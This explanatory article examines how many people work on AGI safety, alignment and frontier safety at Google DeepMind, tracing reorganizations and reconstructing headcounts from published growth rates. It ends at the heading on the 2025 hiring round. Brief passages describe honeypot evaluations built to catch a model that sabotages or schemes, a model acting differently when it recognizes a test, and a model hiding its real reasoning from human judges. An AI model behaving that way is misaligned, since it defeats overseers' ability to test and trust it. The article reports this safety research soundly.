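# The size of Google DeepMind's AGI safety, alignment and frontier safety teams

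## Who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and what a headcount measures

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory and develops Gemini, the family of models behind the company's chatbot and parts of its search engine and cloud business. According to its website, the lab combines two older groups, DeepMind, which started in 2010 to build general AI systems, and Google Brain, which began inside Google a year later. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as its head from the co-founder Demis Hassabis in August 2026. He still regards artificial general intelligence as the lab's guiding ambition, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

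Google (2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Google DeepMind wants to build AGI and employs people to keep it from doing serious harm. As of December 2026, neither Google nor Google DeepMind appears to publish an audited or regularly updated count of those people. The only figure traceable to someone who leads the work is a range of 30 to 50, from a 2024 forum comment, and it covers a single specialist team.

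Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster from which humanity could never recover. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model can do specific things that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's yearly account of its work on responsible AI, describes how it compares the test results with fixed thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The Frontier Safety Framework contains the rules for what happens when a model reaches one of these levels.

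### Three circles of staff

The people who do this work can be divided into three groups. These groups are not on Google's organization chart, and some people would fit in two of them, but a headcount for one group is badly misleading if a reader takes it for another.

The narrowest group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which Rohin Shah leads. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call it the main group at the lab working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say it deals with more severe harms, from more advanced AI, than the rest of Google DeepMind does.

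One of its tasks is to build what the team calls honeypot evaluations. Researchers adapt a situation from a model's real use to give the model an opportunity for sabotage that a well-behaved model would be very unlikely to take, then record what it does. They prefer real situations because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Shah and Farquhar doubt that the method would catch a very competent schemer but hope it will catch early ones. Like much of the team's work, these evaluations are meant for systems somewhat more advanced than today's.

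A wider group around ASAT works on making the current models safe. Its best-documented part is the Gemini Safety team. According to *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, a 2026 Google DeepMind job advertisement, that team is accountable for the "safety and fairness behavior" of the latest Gemini models. A typical task is to harden Gemini against users who try to talk it into helping with serious abuse, while keeping it as helpful as possible. The team does this in post-training, the stage at which developers use examples and rewards to shape the behavior of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. It also designs the evaluations that reveal where the behavior still falls short. This work doesn't require a belief that AGI is near or possible.

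These two groups have become harder to distinguish. Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because the work took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. Now an ASAT subgroup called Deep Alignment works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production.

The broadest count includes responsibility, security, policy and trust-and-safety staff, some of them in the lab and many elsewhere in Google. In 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for an *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* to study emerging risks such as persuasion and robotics and turn the findings into guidelines. Google also has a Content Adversarial Red Team, whose specialists pose as malicious users and look for failures that standard tests would miss. The team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images,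 video and AI agents, and child safety is among its subjects. All of this is safety work in the ordinary sense, but it has little to do with ASAT's research agenda, and someone who asks how many people at Google "work on AI safety" may or may not mean to include it.

### Teams, functions and working time

Even within one circle, a headcount can cover either a team or a function. A team is a set of people who report, directly or through others, to the same manager, while a function is a kind of work, whoever does it. The two often match in a small company. At Google they no longer match, and the clearest case is Frontier Safety, the work of testing the most capable models for severe risks and preparing safeguards.

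When Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, ASAT did much of the relevant work itself. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar report, the work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". For the Gemini 3 Pro risk assessment, they write, ASAT contributed evaluations of stealth (a model's ability to act without being noticed) and situational awareness (its knowledge of its own circumstances), while partner teams contributed the research on harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. A headcount of Frontier Safety as a function should include those partners, whom a count of ASAT leaves out, and would probably have risen a good deal since 2024 even if ASAT had hired no one.

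The drift has a practical reason. In a summary of his 2026 interview with Shah, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that the bottleneck on Shah's team has moved from finding the ideal approach to getting an obviously useful one adopted inside a complicated organization. Adoption takes the time of people in other departments. The team's probes, for example, are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse, and putting them into production touched many parts of Google's infrastructure. Google presumably counts the engineers who maintain those parts as infrastructure staff.

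Some of the arrangements do not appear on an organization chart. In June 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a program manager to lead a "virtual team" that would design safety measures for the Gemini app together with the people who build the models. In corporate usage, a virtual team is a group whose members work together but report to different managers. The lab's review bodies are also hard to include in a headcount. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, analyzes the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Ibrahim's decisions may affect safety more than those of a dozen researchers, but few people would count a chief operating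 officer among the safety staff.

Her case also shows why it matters whether a figure is a headcount or a number of full-time equivalents. A headcount is the number of people employed in a unit, however much of their time goes to the work in question. Full-time equivalents measure working time, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as two heads but one full-time equivalent. The two numbers should be close for a team like ASAT, where safety research is the whole job, but the headcount can be several times larger for a function spread over many departments, where many contributors may each spend only an afternoon a week on it. The 2024 range is a number of people, and no published source gives the equivalent in working time.

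Every count therefore depends on a rule for whom to include. The rule has to cover interns, contractors and managers, as well as the many outside researchers who work with ASAT. Shah and Farquhar mention advising on more than 70 pieces of external work in two years. These collaborators contribute to the team's output and appear on its papers, but a count of employees should exclude them.

### Growth, hiring and transfers

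Growth rates need the same care, because a team can grow without the company employing anyone new. Take an invented team of 20 people. Over a year it hires 4 people from outside the company, 2 of its members quit, and 6 people join it by transfer from other departments:

20 + 4 − 2 + 6 = 28

The team has grown by 8 people, or 40%. Only 4 of its members are new to the company, and the company's total staff has risen by 2.

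Whether the company now does more safety work depends on where the 6 transfers came from. If they used to work on advertising, 8 more people do safety work than a year ago. If they already did safety work in another department, only 2 more do, and the rest of the 40% growth comes from reorganization. If the transfers also keep half of each week for their old jobs while everyone else works full time, the team has 28 people but only 25 full-time equivalents. A manager could then in good faith report growth of 40% by headcount or 25% by working time.

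ASAT's leaders gave growth rates in 2024 but did not say how much of the growth came from new hires. According to Wiblin's summary, Google DeepMind was hiring less than its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI at the time of the interview. That helps in judging how many people were joining from outside, but a team that hires slowly can still grow quickly through transfers.

Transfers can also shrink a unit without anyone losing a job. TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile*, an Italian news report, covers the decision to move the lab's responsibility team of about 90 people to Google's global affairs division, and stresses that the move was neither a cut nor a closure. The transfer reduces Google DeepMind's headcount without changing Google's.

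### Where the figures come from

Most public information about ASAT comes from posts, comments and interviews by its leaders, who are best placed to know its size. These statements are good evidence of who leads the team, what it works on and where its leaders draw its boundaries. When leaders give a headcount, they can also explain what it includes, which hardly any other source can do. But nobody outside checks these numbers, and the leaders choose when to give them. Neither of the two posts that Shah and Farquhar published in July 2026 contains a headcount. The second is also a recruitment notice, written to attract applicants, so readers should allow for a favourable description of the team.

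Press reports that draw on internal messages can supply a figure that the leaders leave out, the size of a company-defined unit on a known date. The figure for the responsibility team is an example, since the team's move became known through an internal email. Such reports are usually weakest in how they label the unit. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) refers to an "AI safety team" in its headline but to an AI responsibility team in the summary beneath. The group that moved came from the outermost of the three circles, though a hurried reader could easily conclude from the headline that Google had moved its existential-risk researchers, who are a different group.

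A job advertisement is good evidence that a team exists and of what it is supposed to do, but not of how many people it has, because one advertisement may cover several vacancies or a post that is never filled. Google's yearly report is more informative about activity than about staff, since ten people or a hundred could have carried out the 350 red-team exercises.

Outsiders have tried to work out who does safety research at Google DeepMind from public information. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists seven groups at the lab and names six people. Lists like this help show how the work is organized, but they are a poor basis for a headcount because they omit staff who never publish, while counting paper authors adds collaborators employed elsewhere.

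Company filings are the closest to an audited source but the least specific. Alphabet, Google's parent company, states its total workforce in its annual report, and British companies must give their average number of employees in their accounts. These figures cover legal entities, not research teams. Farquhar and Shah expect most recruits to be most productive in San Francisco or London, so a British filing would probably leave out part of ASAT and count the rest together with everyone else on the same payroll. Filings are mainly useful for comparing a safety team with the total staff, once the team's size is known.

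## Up to April 2024: two alignment teams, the merger with Google Brain and a new safety organization

DeepMind had a technical safety group well before the merger. Jan Leike, one of its early members, described its size in words rather than numbers. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Leike, Viktoriya Krakovna and Pedro Ortega into the group, so it had at least three members. Leike also held a post at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The group may have had other members before these three, since it was unclear when DeepMind had formed it and the lab did not answer a request for comment.

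Leike gave a fuller account in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). He worked on how to make AGI safe, as part of the "technical AI safety team". He said the team was "very small" when he applied and DeepMind was still building it up. All three of the company's founders interviewed him, which he thought was unusual. When Wiblin asked whether he had many colleagues on safety or just a handful, Leike said "we don't have that many people yet". The interview appeared in March 2018, but Leike described a paper from June 2017 as recent, so his answer probably refers to the team in 2017.

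That paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, is an example of the team's work. The researchers wanted to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to score new behavior as the person would. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the robot to earn high scores. If the person stops giving feedback too early, the robot gets into positions that the predictor wasn't trained on, and the predictor may give high scores to meaningless behavior.

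The paper also shows why it is hard to estimate the team's size from its publications. It was a collaboration with OpenAI, and only three of its six authors worked at DeepMind. One of the three was Shane Legg, the company's co-founder, whom few people would count as a member of the safety team. DeepMind also had research engineers who turned researchers' ideas into working code, and Leike did not say whether he was including them when he talked about the people on his team.

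Leike blamed the small numbers on a shortage of candidates. He said DeepMind would have liked to hire more people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience, but too few people with that background were excited about safety. He considered the talent gap much larger than the funding gap. In a December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he was still looking for research engineers, research scientists and interns. Growth in these years therefore seems to have come at least partly from outside recruitment, and Leike himself had come from a postdoctoral post in Oxford.

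An exact number exists for a different group, the unit DeepMind launched in October 2017 to study the ethical challenges of AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), the unit had eight staff and DeepMind wanted to triple that within a year, which would have made 24. Its heads were Verity Harding, who had run public policy for Google's European business, and the technology consultant Sean Legassick. The unit belongs to the broadest of the three circles because its remit went beyond technical work. The figure of eight may well turn up in a search for the size of DeepMind's safety team in 2017, but it doesn't apply to Leike's team.

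The *State of AI Report 2021*, an annual review by investors, put the number of researchers working full-time on AI safety at the major labs at fewer than 50. If that is right, DeepMind must have had well below 50, since OpenAI had safety researchers too. This is only a rough ceiling, because "researchers" may leave out engineers, "full-time" leaves out anyone who split their time between safety and other work, and people disagree about what counts as safety.

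### The Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams in 2022

By 2022 the technical group had grown enough to have subteams. Two of them recruited together that May through an online post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, which described them as "two of the subteams of DeepMind Technical AGI Safety". The wording suggests that there were others, so a full count of both would give only a minimum for the whole group.

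The Alignment Team worked on what it called intent alignment, which meant preventing an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects at once. Some were conceptual, such as one on what happens when AI becomes so sophisticated that people can judge it only by its results, not by how it reached them. Others were experimental, such as developing tools to understand how large language models work and studying grokking, in which a model that seems to have only memorized its training examples suddenly learns to solve new ones. To start a project, a member had to convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, then find enough colleagues to join.

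Scalable Alignment had fewer, more focused projects and used the strongest models available. It wanted very capable AI to do what people want, even when people struggle to work out what that is. Post-training usually relies on human judgements of a model's answers, but the team saw that the judges might miss a subtle error, the model might hide its real reasoning, and a model that reasons well in one situation might fail in another.

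One proposed remedy for the first problem was debate, in which two AI agents argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge follows a single exchange instead of checking every relevant consideration. An agent could still win with a plausible justification that it made up after reaching its answer, so the team also wanted models to reveal the reasoning that had actually produced the answer. The team planned red-teaming to find failures too rare to appear in normal use.

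Neither the post nor its replies give the size of either team. The post lists six kinds of role. Alignment wanted research scientists and research engineers, while Scalable Alignment wanted research engineers, software engineers, and research scientists with backgrounds in either machine learning or cognitive science. If DeepMind filled each kind of role at least once, six or more people joined, but the number of vacancies is unknown and some recruits may have replaced people who left. The post also mentions that more than 100 people attended a two-hour alignment workshop, which the Alignment Team had recently held as part of its effort to explain its ideas to other researchers at DeepMind, but this figure is not a count of the team's staff.

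Rohin Shah, who was answering applicants' questions, wrote that the team received so many applications that it had to filter out people with no interest in alignment before the interviews. Twice he took the blame when applicants complained of a slow reply. This differs greatly from Leike's situation in 2017, but Leike was short of qualified candidates, and a backlog of applications does not show that this shortage had ended.

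Shah also confirmed that the jobs were in London and that DeepMind did not allow remote work, so a count of these two teams' new recruits in 2022 only needs to cover the London office. A count made after the merger with Google Brain, which had developed within an American company, also needs to cover offices outside London.

The teams did not expect to hold another hiring round that year, and they invited applications from people who could not start for up to a year. Some of the people they chose in 2022 may therefore have started in 2023 and counted toward the 39% growth that ASAT's leaders later reported for that year.

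### The merger of April 2023

On April 20, 2023, Hassabis (2023) told his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research would become a single unit. The individual moves he described were those of senior managers. Eli Collins joined the leadership as vice president of product, and Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership, reporting to Koray Kavukcuoglu. A new Scientific Board with members from both groups would oversee the direction of research. Hassabis wrote of building general AI "safely and responsibly", but he didn't name a safety team or say how many people were moving.

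The merger could raise a count of DeepMind's safety staff even if nobody was hired, changed duties or moved to a safety team. A Brain researcher who studied how to make models more reliable would not have been counted as DeepMind staff before the merger. Afterwards, the same researcher worked for Google DeepMind, and a count using a broad definition of safety work would include them.

The number of people reporting into the Technical AGI Safety group should have stayed the same, unless managers reassigned people afterwards. But the lab's total staff grew immediately, so a safety group of the same size became a smaller share of it.

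It is also slightly unclear which groups formed the new lab. A year later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it had brought together Google Brain, DeepMind and "other researchers" who worked on increasingly general AI. Hassabis had mentioned only Google Brain and DeepMind.

Google Research kept at least some of its Responsible AI teams, which studied problems such as fairness and later became important for the count. Fortune (2021) reported that Google had put its responsible AI work under one leader in 2021, after the researcher Timnit Gebru's acrimonious departure had angered employees. The new leader was Marian Croak, an executive who had been working on the reliability of Google's sites. She reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI. Croak acknowledged that the field was full of conflict and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or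 safety, are we going to use?", a question that anyone counting the people in the field also has to answer.

Google then promised to double its AI ethics team. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) found that the company offered few details. A Google manager told the outlet that bringing the teams under one organization had given them more structure and visibility within the company. A less positive insider said that he and his colleagues had to work hard to convince people outside the research organization that ethics made their products better, and that product teams went ahead without them if they failed.

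A promise to double a team helps little in estimating its headcount without the starting number and some evidence that the company kept the promise. Google would soon move these people, among others, into Google DeepMind.

### The changes of early 2024

Google reorganized its responsibility staff again in early 2024, starting outside Google DeepMind. In January it split up its Responsible Innovation team. In April, Pichai told employees that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was putting more money into testing AI. He probably meant the Responsible Innovation staff, perhaps among others, but he gave no names or numbers.

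The missing number does not affect a count of safety staff inside Google DeepMind, because these people worked outside the lab both before and after the move. It could matter a good deal for a count of the whole company. A count that had always included Trust and Safety but never the other teams would rise by the number of people who moved, even though nobody was new to safety work, while a count that included both would stay the same.

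Anca Dragan became head of Google DeepMind's new AI Safety and Alignment organization early in 2024. By August it contained ASAT, the Gemini Safety team and a group that worked on value pluralism, the question of how AI should serve people whose values conflict. Pichai did not mention Dragan's organization or its size in the responsibility and safety section of his April note.

Much of the new organization consisted of people who already worked on safety. Getting a new director did not add members to ASAT, but a figure for "the safety organization at Google DeepMind" would now include two other groups. Any posts the lab created for Dragan's organization would be real growth, but the public record does not separate them from existing ones. Dragan is also an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, so she adds one to the headcount but possibly less than one full-time equivalent.

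The lab was also losing people. UKTN (2024) noted that the British government's AI Safety Institute had announced Geoffrey Irving's appointment in February. In a headcount, his departure counts the same as a new graduate's, but he was closely associated with debate, which Scalable Alignment had proposed in 2022 as one way to help human judges.

The April 2024 transfer went in the other direction, with Pichai announcing that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The same reorganization brought in Google Research's model-building groups, so the lab's broad safety staff and its total staff both grew, while Google as a whole employed no more people than before. The announcement didn't add anyone to ASAT, since Pichai wrote of moving teams into the lab, not merging them with the alignment researchers.

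The transfer may have improved safety work without adding people to it. If the insider who spoke to Tech Brew was right, the Responsible AI staff had been too far from the people who made product decisions, and the same number of people might achieve more working alongside the builders of Gemini. Pichai also expected the changes to make accountability clearer. He gave no evidence for this in his announcement, and whether it happened could not be judged from a headcount.

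About 90 people were on the responsibility team that was due to leave the lab in September 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many Responsible AI staff moved in 2024. Some of those staff may have ended up under Helen King, who led the team of 90 and was already Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility in May 2024. However, Pichai did not say whom they would report to, and Semafor's *Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations* (2024) gave King's title without the size or membership of her team. There were also more than two years of hiring and departures between the move and the later figure.

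The table below lists the dated changes. In its last column, "technical" means the group that worked on AGI safety and alignment, and "broad" means everyone at the lab who did responsibility, ethics or safety work.

| Date | Change | People moved or hired | Effect on a count of safety staff inside DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | DeepMind launches an ethics unit | 8 at the launch, with a plan for 24 | Broad: up by as many of the 8 as were new to this work. Technical: none |
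| May 2022 | Alignment and Scalable Alignment recruit | Unknown | Technical and broad: up by the new posts, less any departures |
| April 2023 | DeepMind and Google Brain merge | Unknown | Broad: up by any Brain staff who worked on safety. Technical: no known change |
| January 2024 | Google splits up its Responsible Innovation team | Unknown | None, if the staff moved to Trust and Safety, outside the lab |
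| Early 2024 | Dragan's AI Safety and Alignment organization begins | Unknown | Existing teams under a new head, plus an unknown number of new posts |
| February 2024 | The AI Safety Institute announces Irving's appointment | 1 | Technical and broad: down by 1 |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams move from Google Research | Unknown | Broad: up by everyone who moved, all by transfer. Technical: no known change |

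The entries for 2024 are relevant to the 37% growth that ASAT's leaders reported for the first part of that year, because some of it may have come from colleagues who changed teams while the lab was reorganizing. In a team of 30, three such transfers would add ten percentage points to growth.

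## August 2024: growth of 39% and 37%, and a range of 30 to 50 people

Four months after Pichai announced the transfer of the Responsible AI teams, the leaders of the technical group wrote that it had grown "by 39% last year, and by 37% so far this year" (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). Their post, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, summarized the group's recent research and appeared on August 20 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment. It didn't give the number of people at any date, and a reader asked for it in the comments. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar still referred to the post as their last major update.

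### The team and the organization around it

By August 2024 the technical group had become ASAT, which Shah and colleagues divided into two parts. AGI Alignment's research subteams included mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal activity to work out how it produces its output, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Frontier Safety worked on the Frontier Safety Framework and developed and ran the tests for dangerous capabilities.

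The research was varied for a group of this size. The interpretability researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, so that a person has some chance of understanding each one. They released a full set, Gemma Scope, for two of Google's smaller models. The oversight researchers tested debate, which had been on Scalable Alignment's agenda in 2022, with weaker models as judges. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate helped the judge significantly less than seeing the information did, although theory suggested that the two should help about equally. When everyone had the same information, debate did not improve the weak judges' performance. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and suspected that the models were bad at judging them.

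Frontier Safety had tested Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 for dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues were pleased that their "small team" had led the strategy for the whole of Google, which uses its most capable models in many products. The staff behind those products presumably had to help put the Framework into practice, so even in 2024 some frontier safety work was done by people outside the team.

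The team worked with people outside it on several projects, which did not change its headcount. Farquhar led a study, published in *Nature*, of how to detect a model's false answers by checking whether its output is consistent, and other teams at Google then developed the method further. ASAT members worked with the lab's Ethics and Responsibility teams on the ethics of AI assistants. They also worked with collaborators outside the company on much of their causal incentives research, which uses cause and effect to analyze what an AI agent would have reason to do. ASAT had also decided to stop trying to explain grokking and similar puzzles of how networks learn, because the work had mostly not produced the safety benefits it hoped for. That decision did not have to reduce the headcount, since anyone working on those puzzles could move to another project.

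Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led ASAT, and Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. Shah and colleagues didn't say who led which part. Most counts would probably leave Legg out, since a sponsor supports a team from above. A strict count of ASAT might or might not include Dragan, because she also ran the AI Safety and Alignment organization it belonged to.

Her organization had two other units, Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on value pluralism. Shah and colleagues gave no headcount or growth rate for either unit, or for the organization as a whole. The 39% and 37% apply only to ASAT, not to everyone who reported to Dragan.

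The post names seven members of the team as mentors in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced researchers. With the four leaders, that makes eleven people, little more than a third of 30, the lowest figure the leaders considered reasonable, so the names are little help in estimating the team's size.

### The answer in the comments

A reader asked how many people were now in AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. The reply, in the comments beneath Google DeepMind's post, was that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on how one draws the boundaries.

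Rohin Shah almost certainly wrote this reply. Its writer must have calculated the growth rates for the post, because the reply includes the words "I chose one specific but arbitrary way of drawing the boundaries" about them. That leaves the three authors and perhaps a close colleague. Shah had published the post on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's larger sister site, and another reader addressed him by name in the discussion of debate further down. As one of the team's four leaders, he was in a good position to know its size, although an informal answer to a stranger's question is not an official company statement.

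Shah's range reflects different reasonable definitions of who counts, rather than a margin of error. A strict definition gives 30 and a generous one gives 50, and every number in between may also be right for some definition. He could presumably have counted exactly once he had chosen a definition. The midpoint, 40, is therefore not a best estimate, and it may not correspond to any group that a manager would recognize.

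Shah explicitly left out people who worked on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to make them misbehave). This must exclude most of Gemini Safety. He gave these as examples, so even his widest count may have left out other groups. Voices of All in Alignment was probably one, because the reader had asked only about AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety.

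Shah didn't list the 20 people between the narrow and the wide definition, but another exchange beneath the post suggests who they were. A reader wondered why ASAT seemed to do so little practical work that could make today's models safer, such as attacking them and then training them to withstand the attacks. A member of the team replied that there was no sharp line between ASAT and Gemini Safety. Most projects at Gemini Safety, and several at ASAT, aimed at safety practices that the lab could test immediately. One ASAT example was activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity while it runs. Someone working on such a project could reasonably be placed on either side of that line.

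The team did not go further in that direction because, according to a reply in the same exchange, most of the work needed to make current models safe had little relevance to AGI safety. The writer guessed that focusing only on that work would slow ASAT's research progress about tenfold. Other teams did most of the practical work and usually did not publish it, because it was largely a matter of getting known techniques to run in real products.

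Interns and students could account for more of the difference. ASAT's members often worked with students and outside researchers, and at least one researcher was an intern at Gemini Safety that August. Shah didn't say whether either end of his range included interns at ASAT.

### Working backwards to the start of 2023

The team's earlier size can be estimated from the two growth rates and the range for its final size. Nobody at Google DeepMind has published the estimates below. They are based on the assumptions that "last year" means the calendar year 2023, that "so far this year" means January 1 to August 20, 2024, and that Shah's range applied on the day of the post. Both rates are also applied to both ends of the range, although Shah had calculated them for only one boundary.

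The rates have to be multiplied, because the 37% applies to a team that had already grown by 39%:

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

The two growth rates compound, so the team was about 90% larger in August 2024 than at the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90).

Dividing the range by 1.37 gives the size at the start of 2024:

30 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 22 and 50 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 36

Dividing again by 1.39 takes the reconstruction back to the start of 2023.

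| Date | Narrow definition | Wide definition | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | about 16 | about 26 | Reconstruction |
| Start of 2024 | about 22 | about 36 | Reconstruction |
| August 20, 2024 | 30 | 50 | Shah's reply |

The 39% growth corresponds to a net gain of only 6 to 10 people in 2023, and the 37% to 8 to 14 in the following months. One person more or fewer at the start of 2024 would have changed the second rate by several percentage points, so the difference between the two rates means very little.

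While the two alignment teams of 2022 still existed, one of Shah's colleagues wrote in a forum discussion that they had about 20 to 25 full-time equivalents between them, not counting a separate team for AGI strategy and governance. This older estimate is a rough check on the reconstructed 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, and it supports the upper part of that range. If the estimate still held at the start of 2023 and the team then grew at the published rates, it would have reached about 38 to 48 people by August 2024.

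The fit is encouraging but not conclusive, because the colleague was estimating working time, while Shah gave a number of people. It is also unclear what happened to the strategy and governance team. If its members later counted as part of ASAT, the starting figure for 2023 should be higher than 20 to 25, and the published growth rates would give a larger team in 2024, possibly above Shah's range.

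Another check is possible because headcounts are whole numbers, so a small team can grow only by certain percentages. A team of 22 can grow by 36%, to 30 people, or by 41%, to 31, but it can't grow by 37%. No whole-number sequence that ends between 30 and 50 gives 39% followed by 37% under ordinary rounding. Growth from 23 people to 32 and then to 44 comes very close, at 39.1% followed by exactly 37.5%. Somebody who dropped the decimals would report this as 39% and 37%.

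The sequence shows that the published figures are compatible with one another, but 44 is at most a reasonable guess at the team's size on Shah's chosen boundary. The figure of 23 agrees with his colleague's estimate, but the argument for 44 depends heavily on how Shah rounded a percentage. It also fails if he counted part-time staff as fractions, or if the boundary he used for the growth rates gave a total outside the range he later called defensible.

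### The pace in 2024 and the October repost

The two percentages look almost the same, which suggests steady growth, but they cover different lengths of time. The 39% took a whole year and the 37% took less than eight months. August 20 was the 233rd day of a year that had 366, so if the pace had held until the end of December, the growth for 2024 would have been:

1.37^(366/233) ≈ 1.64

Growth of 37% by August 2024 is equivalent to an annual rate of 64%, well above the 39% for 2023. If growth had continued at that rate, the team would have had between 36 and 60 people by the end of the year.

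There is no reason to think the pace held. Small teams tend to grow in steps, since people hired in one round may start within a few weeks of each other, and a reorganization can add a whole group in a day. If most of the 8 to 14 additional people arrived in one such step, 37% could have been the growth for the entire year. The 64% is useful for comparing the pace of the two periods, but it doesn't measure the team's growth in 2024.

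The same text appeared again in October 2024, in the team's online newsletter. Shah and colleagues had made small edits, such as removing a reference to the readers of the Alignment Forum, but left the sentence about growth unchanged. They most likely reused it without counting again, since 37% growth by mid-October would mean that the team had not grown at all since August 20. The 37% should therefore be dated to August. A reader who finds only the newsletter would date it to October and calculate an annual pace of about 49%, which is too low.

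### Why the boundary has to stay the same

A growth rate is only meaningful if both counts use the same definition. Comparing the reconstructed narrow count for the start of 2024, about 21.9 people before rounding, with the wide count of 50 for August would suggest that the team grew by 128%. Comparing the reconstructed wide count of 36.5 for the start of the year with the narrow count of 30 for August would suggest that it shrank by about 18%. Both results are misleading, even though all four counts are defensible on Shah's terms.

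This could easily happen if a journalist found one figure in an interview and another on a slide a year later, with no indication that the speakers had different groups in mind. That is why it matters that Shah said he had used one specific boundary. He called the choice arbitrary, but even an arbitrary boundary is good enough for measuring growth as long as it stays the same.

Shah also expected that other boundaries would have given similar growth rates. Whether he was right depends on the people who fall inside the wide definition but outside the narrow one. If the narrow group is called the core and the rest the outer group, the growth of the whole is a weighted average:

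growth of the whole = (core's starting share × core's growth) + (outer group's starting share × outer group's growth)

If a core of 22 people grows to 30 (36%) and an outer group of 14 grows to 20 (43%), the whole grows from 36 to 50 (39%). The choice of boundary then makes little difference to the growth rate, and Shah's expectation holds. It would hold in any year when both groups recruited at about the same pace, which is plausible when the same leaders are hiring for both from the same budget.

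The expectation fails when the core and outer groups grow at different rates. For example, if the outer group had 20 people in January and nobody joined it, the whole would have grown by 19%, from 42 people to 50, while the core grew by 36%.

A transfer can cause a much larger gap. Suppose 10 of the outer group's 20 members had arrived together in the spring, when another department handed over a complete team. The outer group would then have started the year with 4 people instead of 14, and the whole would have grown from 26 to 50, or 92%, while the core still grew by 36%. A manager could reasonably report either 92% or 36%, and could also report 39% by counting the transferred team in the outer group from January. Companies often make a similar adjustment in their accounts after a merger, so that investors can compare one year with the next.

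Shah didn't say how he had treated people who changed teams, which matters in a period with so many reorganizations. Transfers are most likely to have affected the figures through Frontier Safety. It was one of the two parts of the team that Shah and colleagues said had "evolved" since their previous post, and some of its members may have been testing models elsewhere in the lab before they joined. His expectation is reasonable for ordinary hiring but uncertain for a year with this many transfers.

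### Hires, departures and experience

Both growth rates are net figures, so they don't show how many people joined or left. A rise from 22 to 30 could mean that 8 people joined and nobody left, or that 14 joined and 6 left. In the second case, nearly half of the 30 people would have been there for less than eight months, and the others would have spent much of their time training them.

Geoffrey Irving, who left for the AI Safety Institute, may have been one of the departures. If he was part of the group as Shah defines it in January 2024, one of the people who joined later only offset his departure in the headcount, whatever their level of experience.

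The August count may also include summer interns who were not there on January 1. If 3 of the 30 people in the narrow definition were interns, the permanent staff grew from 22 to 27, which is 23% instead of 36%. Shah may well have excluded interns, as most managers would, but he didn't say so.

Finally, the rates combine AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, which may have grown at very different speeds. In a hypothetical case where AGI Alignment grew from 16 people to 18 and Frontier Safety from 6 to 12, the total would again have gone from 22 to 30, but alignment research would have gained only two people, while the other six would have been testing models and preparing safeguards. Some difference of this kind is plausible because Google was introducing the Frontier Safety Framework that year and needed people to develop and run its tests, but Shah and colleagues published no separate figures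 for the two parts.

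## 2025: new hiring, new subteams and estimates by outsiders

ASAT opened a public hiring round in February 2025, six months after Shah gave the range of 30 to 50 people. His recruitment notice on the Alignment Forum and his replies to applicants contain several clues about who counted as part of the team and how fast it was growing, though the notice did not include a headcount.

### The February hiring round

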